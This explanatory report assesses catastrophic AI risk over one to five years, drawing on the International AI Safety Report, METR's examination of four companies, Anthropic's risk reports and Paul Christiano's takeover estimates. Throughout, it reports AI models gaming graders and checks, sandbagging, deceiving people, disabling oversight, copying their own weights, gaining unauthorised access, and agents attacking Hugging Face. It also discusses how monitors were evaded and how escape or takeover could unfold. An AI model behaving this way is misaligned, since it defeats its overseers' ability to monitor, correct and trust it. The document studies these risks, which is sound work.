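# Whether current AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and how to judge the risk over the next one to five years

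## What the claim says, and what its words mean

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm far beyond that of an ordinary disaster. The systems at issue are general-purpose programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code on request, and the "agents" that companies build on the same models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how large the risk is and when it might arise. A common view is that today's systems cannot threaten humanity but that systems built within the next few years might.

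A prominent version of the claim comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* summarised the report as finding that present systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats this judgement and cites the report for it.

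The position combines three statements, and each needs its own support. The first is that no existing system could cause a catastrophe on the scale of humanity. Tests and incidents provide direct evidence about this, but it could stop being true whenever a company builds a stronger system. The second is that capability may rise fast enough to make the first statement false within a few years. This is a forecast, so no test of a present system can confirm it. The third, often left unstated, is about what governments and companies should do in the meantime. Someone who accepts the first statement and rejects the second has little reason to act. Two people who accept both can still disagree about what to do, because one fears that early rules will be useless or harmful and the other fears that rules will come too late to prevent the damage.

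Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who later chaired the international report, put the claim in nearly this form in June 2023. Business Insider (2023) reported that he said existing systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk, then asked, "But in one, two, five years?" That October, his essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) argued that the disagreement among researchers was a sign of great uncertainty, which was reason enough for more research into the risks. By October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he was speaking of major risks in five to ten years and warning that people should prepare for them sooner.

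### How large a catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" covers events that differ in size by a factor of many thousands. A paper on AI-enabled terrorism from the Belfer Center at Harvard Kennedy School sets a threshold at the low end. Its co-author Stephen Casper explained in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the threshold came from certain laws on frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts and experienced forecasters, uses a similar number of deaths but a far larger sum of money, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher bar for deaths. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise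 their answers, and it asked 272 experts to rate harms on a five-step scale with "catastrophic" at the top.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defines an AI takeover without using a number. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he describes it as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military.

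| Source | Event | Deaths | Damage | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center paper, in Harvard Gazette | Major AI-enabled terror event | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Must be terrorism |
| LEAP, in Forecasting Research Institute | Major harm event | At least 50 | $100 billion | AI must drive the event |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | For example, more than 1 million | For example, more than $100 billion | Civilisation-scale harm to things like democracy also counts |
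| Christiano and Wiblin | AI takeover | None required | None required | AI systems decide what happens and people cannot stop them |

In the first three rows, an event has to meet only one of the two conditions, human or financial. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to attack a country's payment networks, causing $5 billion in damage but hurting nobody. The attack passes the Belfer threshold but falls far short of LEAP's. On the Delphi scale it is "severe" ($100 million to $10 billion in losses), which is not catastrophic. It is plainly not a takeover. If the attack had also killed 60 hospital patients, it would have met LEAP's threshold too.

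Dividing each definition's financial threshold by its death threshold gives $20 million per death or serious injury for Belfer, $2 billion per death for LEAP, and $100,000 per death for the Delphi study. LEAP therefore requires few deaths relative to its financial threshold, while an event that kills hardly anyone can qualify as a catastrophe in the Delphi study through financial damage alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it is easy to quantify, and that a permanent authoritarian regime, which also counts as catastrophic on their scale, might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

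LEAP reserves the word "catastrophe" for a still larger event, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or roughly 800 million people today. The threshold greatly affects the estimate, so a probability of "AI catastrophe" is almost impossible to interpret without one. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050, but a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by then if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

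Even the most severe outcomes differ from one another. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no say over the long-term future. A takeover, as Christiano uses the word, would count as disempowerment if it were permanent. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he would still call it one if nobody did.

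The claim about present systems concerns humanity as a whole, so it belongs at this upper end. Proof that an AI system had helped to kill 60 people would be grave, but it would not disprove the claim. Even if the claim is true, a disaster that killed thousands could happen.

### Misuse, misalignment and accident

The same harm can have different causes. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, and the system may be working as its developers intended. In misalignment, the system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. An accident can happen without either, when the system makes an error or people rely on it for something it does badly, and the damage spreads.

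AI could lead to a blackout in several ways. Saboteurs could use an AI system to break into the grid operator's computers. An AI agent assigned to keep the number of recorded faults low could suppress the records instead of preventing the faults, until engineers missed a serious one. Forecasting software could misjudge demand on a cold evening. The machine doesn't need to hate anyone in any of these cases. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this point because popular accounts often begin with a machine that turns against its makers.

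LEAP's forecasters put errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure among the most likely sources of a major harm event, alongside cyberattacks. Public discussion tends to leave such accidents out. Axios, for example, names two broad paths to catastrophe, people weaponising AI and people losing control of it.

The categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues list weapons and cyberattacks separately from dangerous capabilities, but concede that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong in both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Takeover is the extreme form. Loss of control could also begin with a human choice, if someone deliberately released a highly autonomous system.

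People often support the claim that current AI cannot threaten humanity by citing the finding that present systems cannot cause a loss of control. That finding is narrower than the claim and does not cover misuse, so evidence for it does not automatically support the claim. The international report is less reassuring about misuse. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

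### Capability, tendency and opportunity

Whether a system does harm depends on more than its abilities. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (how it tends to behave). The Singapore document applies the idea of propensities to control, covering how often and why AI systems use abilities that would undermine it. Sienicki and Sienicki add the system's surroundings, meaning what it is permitted to do, who uses it, and what safeguards are around it.

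An agent might be able to copy itself to another computer and try to do so once in every thousand runs. Being able to copy itself is a capability, and trying to do so at that rate is a tendency. On a machine with no outside connection, the agent has no opportunity to copy itself, so its attempts fail. If a company runs the same agent a million times on connected machines with weak safeguards, it should expect about a thousand attempts that could succeed.

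When someone misuses an AI system, the intention comes from the user, so the system's tendency that matters is how readily it refuses. This is one reason Sienicki and Sienicki reject any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access. Such a formula would give a system with almost no autonomy a risk close to zero, even though a determined person might do great damage with it.

The claim about present systems usually rests only on the inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the abilities a catastrophe would require. For loss of control to occur, according to Axios, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The inability argument is strong while it holds, because a system without the required abilities cannot cause a catastrophe,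 however badly it behaves or however careless its owners are. Once a system has those abilities, safety depends on its behaviour and the barriers around it, both of which can change from one deployment to the next.

### Which systems are "current"

Most people judge AI by the models they can use, but the companies may have stronger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, voluntarily withheld a model called Mythos. While a model is being withheld, a statement that is true of the public models may be false of all the models that exist.

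A model's power also depends on how people run it. Bengio and colleagues describe large gains on difficult reasoning tasks from letting a model use more computing power before it answers. Giving a model tools also adds to its power, as does running many copies on a problem at once. One of Christiano's main examples is the Hugging Face hack, in which many agents that OpenAI was testing took over the group of computers running their evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. Trying one copy of a chatbot would have shown little about what happened there.

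Modified models also matter, because some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that removing such a model's safeguards or strengthening its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. The model in use may then differ from the one the developer tested.

In a claim about the safety of humanity, "current systems" is best read broadly, as the most capable systems that exist on the date of the claim, including those that only their developers use. This reading takes into account the tools that someone could actually give these systems and the number of copies that someone could actually run. Such a broad reading makes the claim harder for outsiders to check. Christiano complained in November 2026 that the companies hold the key information. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de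 OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and had reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results. Outsiders cannot properly weigh unpublished evidence of this kind, whichever conclusion it supports.

The meaning of "today's systems" also depends on when the claim was made. When Bengio used the phrase in June 2023, he meant the generation of GPT-4. The international report appeared in February 2026, before the release of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two models that Casper calls superhumanly good at persistent cyberattacks and at finding software vulnerabilities. The report's judgement may well hold for those models, but citing the report in August does not show that it does.

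### Measuring growth by time horizon

Much of the debate about growth uses a measure developed by METR called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. People first do a set of tasks while being timed, and the AI system then attempts the same tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the system may finish them in minutes.

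In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio showed METR's results for the previous five years. The horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the doubling time stays constant, the growth follows the formula

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start, t the time that has passed and d the doubling time. Take a system with a horizon of one hour and a doubling time of seven months. After 24 months the horizon is 1 × 2^(24/7), or about 11 hours. With a doubling time of four months it would be 2^6, or 64 hours. The forecast is thus very sensitive to d, and the seven-month figure is an old one that averages over several years.

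As a rough check, Bengio and colleagues write in the international report that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. A threefold rise in 12 months means doubling about every seven and a half months. Since the starting point was below ten minutes, the true doubling time was probably somewhat shorter.

Bengio extended the line and found that it reaches human level in five years, but cautioned that the data cover a particular family of tasks. The formula assumes that d does not change, so it would overestimate the horizon if progress stalled and underestimate it if AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI. The horizon also does not measure what a system tends to do or what its surroundings allow it to do.

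The 50% success rate applies to each task, so a plan of ten consecutive tasks, each at the edge of the system's horizon, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts if the failures were independent. A plan that allowed only one attempt would therefore very probably fail, but an attacker who could run a thousand copies, and lost nothing when most of them failed, could expect about one success.

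## The view that present systems cannot take control but their successors might

To escape human control permanently, an AI system would have to complete a long chain of tasks like these, many of them without anyone noticing. Largely for this reason, official and independent assessors have tended to conclude that the systems of early 2026 could not take control from people, though their successors might. In the international report, Bengio and colleagues write that these systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

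This view concerns a severe event in which regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. It does not cover an agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a customer's files, or a slower process in which people hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system working against them.

### What loss of control would require

To escape control, a system would need the capability, the tendency and the opportunity to do so. Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that could help it, but say that experts disagree about which combination it would need and at what level. Their assessment relies mostly on five of these abilities and little on the other two, persuasion and the ability to infer what people believe and want.

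| Ability | What it involves | Evidence in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting as an agent | Making and carrying out plans with tools, despite obstacles | Reliable on some half-hour programming tasks; agents fail on longer tasks and lose track of their progress |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | Relatively simple examples in laboratories |
| Evading oversight | Getting round or disabling monitoring | Laboratory examples, mostly crude |
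| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is in a test | Leading models were starting to show it reliably in experiments |
| Replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | Laboratory examples; models could not reliably complete key steps |

Much of this evidence comes from experiments that researchers designed to bring out the behaviour. In one, they told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when they confronted it. In others, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. When given the opportunity, one model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the model's trained parameters) to a new server. Systems that behaved in these ways typically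 failed at something basic or were detected.

To take control, a system would also have to combine these abilities in sequence, over long periods and outside the laboratory. An agent that can copy itself but cannot obtain a server to run on, or that can fool a monitor for ten minutes but not for a month, would not succeed. Bengio and colleagues judge that the systems they considered could not combine abilities to this degree.

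Some of the evidence was already old when they published it. Their chart of skills relevant to replication shows results that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, obtained with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The makers of both models had released stronger ones by then, so we cannot tell from these results how the best systems of February 2026 would have done.

Experts disagree much more about later systems than about present ones. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

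The case for worrying about successors starts from the same three conditions. Abilities are growing, in part because companies are deliberately building agents that can work alone for longer. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them, which gives no reason to assume that bad tendencies will fade as abilities grow. Companies also have commercial reasons to give agents wider access and spend less on safeguards. These trends do not establish when a loss of control might happen, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether today's abilities and tendencies would scale up to one at all.

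### The inability argument

The judgement about present systems rests mainly on the inability argument, which has four steps:

1. Name a path by which AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. List what a system would need in order to follow that path.
3. Show that present systems lack at least one of these things.
4. Conclude that the risk from this path is low for now.

An AI agent might escape from its developer's computers and run itself elsewhere. To do this, it would have to obtain its own weights, move them out without setting off an alarm, find computing power to run on, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. If no existing system can survive attempts to shut it down, none can complete this path, however capable it is at the other steps.

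This gives the argument a simple mathematical form. A path fails if any one of its requirements is missing, so the probability of a catastrophe by that path cannot exceed the probability of its least likely requirement. With n paths,

P(catastrophe) ≤ m1 + m2 + … + mn + u

where each m is the probability of the least likely requirement on one path, and u is the probability of a catastrophe by a path that nobody listed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in February, covers eight paths for sabotage by an AI system. They include spoiling research on AI safety, planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the data that will train later models, escaping, and distorting decisions in major governments. If each m were 0.1%, the eight together would contribute at most 0.8%. Tests can bring the m values down, but they reveal almost nothing about u.

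A list of specific paths to catastrophe can leave some out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the company's August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that having an answer to eight dangers is weak evidence of safety from a ninth, because the company prepared with those eight in mind. He adds that the eight scenarios centre on intentional harm. He sees the harm in the events at OpenAI that led up to the Hugging Face hack as mostly incidental, done by agents while pursuing something else.

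A list of the abilities a system needs to take control may include some that are unnecessary, so a system that lacks one of them might still succeed. It might also make up for a missing ability with help from a person or by working with many other agents. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine control.

It is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a model that has the ability can still fail a test if the testers gave it poor tools or if it performed below its ability. Underperformance becomes a more serious possibility as models get better at recognising tests. A test can also become too easy to be informative. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that it was less confident than before in its assessment of its strongest internal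 model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

Conclusions that depend on the same premise can also fail together. Anthropic's August report relies on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the company acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared premise is false, and all three fail whenever it is, the chance of total failure rises to about 5%, roughly fifty times as high.

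The conclusion holds only for the systems that the assessors examined. The international report listed sustained work on long tasks among the missing abilities, but that finding already looked less certain in the month the report appeared.

### METR's examination of four companies

Evidence on this point comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, so METR could examine systems stronger than those on sale. This access included the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before acting). The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast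 they were improving.

METR assessed whether these agents were in a position to begin a rogue deployment, running on their own without any human knowing or allowing it. Its framework of means, motive and opportunity closely matches the three conditions in the international report, but METR applied it to particular companies in a particular month.

On means, METR found that agents could do substantial engineering work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which restates the findings, describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth, and anticipating an adversary's actions. The argument that agents were unable to take control could therefore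 no longer safely assume that they could not carry out long tasks, and had to rely more on their weakness at acting undetected against people trying to stop them.

METR drew its evidence about agents' motives from public reports, incidents that companies described to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. It put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment, which figure prominently in the international report. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is reassuring about ambitions to take over, but less so about the risk that an agent starts extra copies of itself to help with a task.

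The evidence on opportunity was mixed. Monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that a current model would find this very hard because it would have to plan in writing, and monitors able to read the researcher's own notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

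METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The *Progress Report* states that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits assume that the company reacts, so they are less reassuring if it fails to notice anything worth investigating or hesitates to switch off agents its staff depend on.

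The assessment covered only misalignment in agents used inside four companies, so its conclusion does not extend to people who misuse AI, agents running at customers' businesses, or developers that took no part. Its finding about rogue deployments also does not settle the risk of an authorized agent quietly spoiling its assigned work, which is closer to what Anthropic means by sabotage. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but does not appear to have published one yet.

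METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges limits on its independence. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions. Any company could also quietly withdraw before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth one took part. METR says its work depends on good relations with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

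### How Anthropic's ratings have changed

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the misalignment risk from its own models since 2025. These ratings concern catastrophic risk, which the *Risk Report* describes as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. They mostly assess indirect harm, in which a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic prioritises cases in which this could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for instance from 4% to 6%.

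The series began in October 2025 with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the models deployed that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible". At the time, Anthropic could argue that its model Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, was bad at covering its tracks even when told to, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

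By February 2026 the first of these points had weakened. Anthropic described its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours. It was using the model heavily for coding and producing data. It still kept the rating at "very low but not negligible", both in the *Risk Report* and in a separate *Sabotage Risk Report* on this model.

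METR (2026) reviewed the document on Opus 4.6 and listed the four general claims it relies on. One is that any model trained under Anthropic's standard practices in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. This claim is about what models tend to do, so it could remain true even if they gained every ability they now lack, but tests of ability cannot support it. METR also notes that the document is narrow and does not aim to cover other possible harms from frontier AI.

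Anthropic's wording first shifted in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. The company called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. The *System Card* released with the model (2026) describes it as having no significant coherent misaligned goals, yet as probably posing the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on harder climbs, where the added danger can outweigh the added care. Better behaviour on each task therefore does not guarantee a lower total risk. If a model makes half as many serious errors per task but people give it ten times as many serious tasks, the expected number of errors rises fivefold.

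In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 with a risk rating of "very low". The summary of the accompanying document first put the risk at "low", and on 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected it to match the detailed section. Seven weeks later, the August report raised the rating to "low". That report covered both Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was only somewhat more capable, so the change cannot have had much to do with a large increase in capability.

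The company's confidence had changed. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes those involving its own models. In three cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet. In a fourth, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In all four cases, the testers had intentionally switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

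According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's detailed claims still pointed to "very low", but the company chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic (2026) again referred to increased uncertainty after the incident disclosures. The incidents are weak evidence that the models could permanently escape human control, but they are relevant to the assumption that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz stresses that the company discovered its three cases only in a retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

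The rating is a word rather than a probability, so a reader cannot tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low". The rise could be from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, or from 1% to 3%.

### Companies that grade themselves

Anthropic chose the dangers to cover, gathered most of the evidence and picked the rating, and it has a commercial interest in a low one. Even an honest company can also be wrong about its own safeguards. The February *Risk Report* also rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible", and listed filters that block help with biological weapons among the protections behind that rating. Anthropic admitted in the August report that these filters had not been running on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap highlighted by The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with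 its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The February rating therefore relied partly on a safeguard that had a large gap at the time.

Outsiders know of this gap because Anthropic disclosed it, and Mowshowitz, who disputes many of the company's arguments, credits it with revealing alarming things it could have kept quiet. But a company that discloses on its own terms also decides when it has answered enough. US Representative Casar's follow-up letter about the summer's incidents listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). One was whether the company, having reviewed 141,006 test runs, could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

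Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that outside review has begun and that reviewers see more than companies publish. For its review of the 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, although companies provide the access and computing credits it uses. Review can also lead to changes in what companies publish. After examining Anthropic's evidence on automated research, METR (2026) said it expected the company to update the public version.

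This answers part of the objection. A reviewer with access to internal documents can find errors that people without that access could not, and METR's examination of four companies did not depend on any one company's account of itself. But all of this review required the companies' consent, and they have not sought outside review for every report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an external review of the August report, which raised the rating to "low", but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it.

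## The view that the danger is months away or already here

METR expected its more reassuring findings about rogue deployments to weaken within months. Paul Christiano thinks the remaining safety margin could be gone within a year. He argues that developers may soon build a system that could take over, that companies and governments are not ready to stop it, and that current training methods already produce agents inclined to misbehave. He does not claim that any existing system could take over. The danger is already here only in the sense that AI systems have started to misbehave before they are able to take over.

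Christiano (2026) set out the core of the argument on 9 September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He expanded on it in November in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and later led AI safety work for the US government. He sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI but gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

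### From high scores to loss of control

The argument begins with how companies train agents through reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. For example, an agent asked to repair a faulty program might be scored on how many checks the program passes. The agent can repair the fault or tamper with the checks, and if the grader cannot tell the difference, training rewards both. Christiano writes that such training could, in theory, lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done, because doing so can help them obtain reward. He thinks recent incidents show that this is more than a theoretical possibility.

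80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that published the lectures, summarises Christiano as saying that models penalised for cheating sometimes cheat more cleverly instead. Training can penalise only the cheating that the grader detects. If a grader catches nine in ten crude cheats but only one in ten subtle ones, training will discourage the crude kind and still reward most of the subtle kind. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) under control, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026).

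Christiano fears that companies will not have years to find a better method, because AI systems may soon do the work of improving AI. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, and Christiano's own estimate ranges from several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would make further improvements. If this loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, Christiano thinks six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He calls the evidence for such a strong loop very uncertain.

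He also thinks institutions are unprepared for progress at that speed. He told Patel that companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. He also worries about their computer security. Constantin reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their algorithmic work. If a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months, possibly six to 12. Fixing it could therefore take as long as the period he is most worried about. He admits that few people agree with him about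 stopping.

Switching off a dangerous system could also be harder than it sounds. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) covers the second lecture, in which he pointed out that people who give up such systems run risks while other companies and countries keep using them. The systems might also disrupt attempts to coordinate a shutdown.

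The weakest inference is from an AI cheating on a test to an AI taking control of a country. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), explains how one might lead to the other. On a hard enough task, an agent's best route to a high score may be to take over the grading. If people would reverse this once they discovered it, the agent has a reason to hide what it has done or to take over more of the company's systems, and it might go further to protect what it has gained. Mowshowitz accepts this logic but suspects that many people do not, and he lists ways the process could stop early: the agent could get its reward and seek no further control, it could hold back because of the risks, or people could notice while the damage was still easy to repair.

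Christiano's argument requires only one group of misbehaving agents to get through all these stages before anyone stops it, since one successful takeover would be enough. The case for expecting that within a year depends heavily on how fast AI capabilities grow.

### What Christiano's numbers refer to

Christiano gave several figures between September and November, and reports of them have not always kept the conditions attached.

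| Date in 2026 | Event | Period | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September, statement | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Next year | 4% | All things considered |
| 9 September, statement | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Next three years | 15% | All things considered |
| 9 November, lecture | AI takeover | Next three years | "High risk", no number | None stated |
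| 9 November, lecture | AI takeover | None stated | "Something like a coin flip" | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way |
| 10 November, lecture | Sustained acceleration of AI progress | None stated | About two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier | Low confidence in the data |
| 16 November, interview | AI takeover | Next year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None stated |
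| 16 November, interview | AI takeover | Next year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
| 16 November, interview | Superintelligence | Next year | Maybe one in three | Development continues on its current path without slowing |

None of the takeover figures comes from a quantitative model. In September Christiano described his percentages as subjective beliefs that roughly convey how big he thinks the problem is. In the first lecture he said that there is also no set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate, and that someone else might say 10%, 50% or 90%.

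Headlines reported the November interview as a forecast of about 10%, which would be two and a half times his September figure of 4%. But his wording was looser. In terms of ratios, 4% was already "more like" 10% than 1%, because it is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. The rest of the interview clearly shows that he had become more worried, but not by how much.

Christiano's sentence about the coin flip gives no date. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) applies it to the next three years, which is a natural reading because Christiano had just spoken of a high risk within three years. He said he hoped the probability was much lower, since developers will not in fact go as fast as they can, but he called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

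The one-in-three figure concerns the arrival of superintelligence, which would make a takeover possible without making it certain. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, the two estimates fit together as follows:

P(takeover) = P(superintelligence) × P(takeover if superintelligence arrives)

If the first term is one third, the second must be 30% to give a takeover risk of 10%. Christiano puts the risk at full speed significantly above 10%, so the second term must be significantly above 30%. Someone who agreed with him about everything except speed, and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in 30, would estimate a tenth of his risk.

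The speed of progress also changed his mind in the autumn. He told Patel that his views had shifted a lot because of AI systems' results on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and again because of reports from Anthropic and METR, which were consistent with AI progress having roughly doubled in pace over six to 12 months. In the lectures, according to Infobae, he cited a benchmark of jobs that take freelance workers about ten hours. AI systems had done under 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now did around 40%. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power.

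This evidence concerns what AI systems can do. The main reports on the Hugging Face incident came out before his September statement, so the 4% already reflected them. A reader who finds the incident alarming but doubts the evidence on speed therefore has little reason to accept the change in his view between September and November. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, sees a substantial risk of passing the point of no return in 2027, but he thinks people revised their forecasts too much after METR's report.

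Hinton's tone at the lectures had changed as well. Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that he told the audience he and his colleagues had assumed networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing, and conceded that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. He compared controlling it to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult. On the second night he was more hopeful, saying that people could avoid the risks if they took Christiano's warning seriously and that there was still time to act. This adds a respected voice to the warning, but the comparison with a child is about how hard control would be and gives no evidence of when the danger would arrive.

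### The Hugging Face incident

Christiano's main evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models on the ExploitGym benchmark. It ran many agents at once, each in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, did most of what followed.

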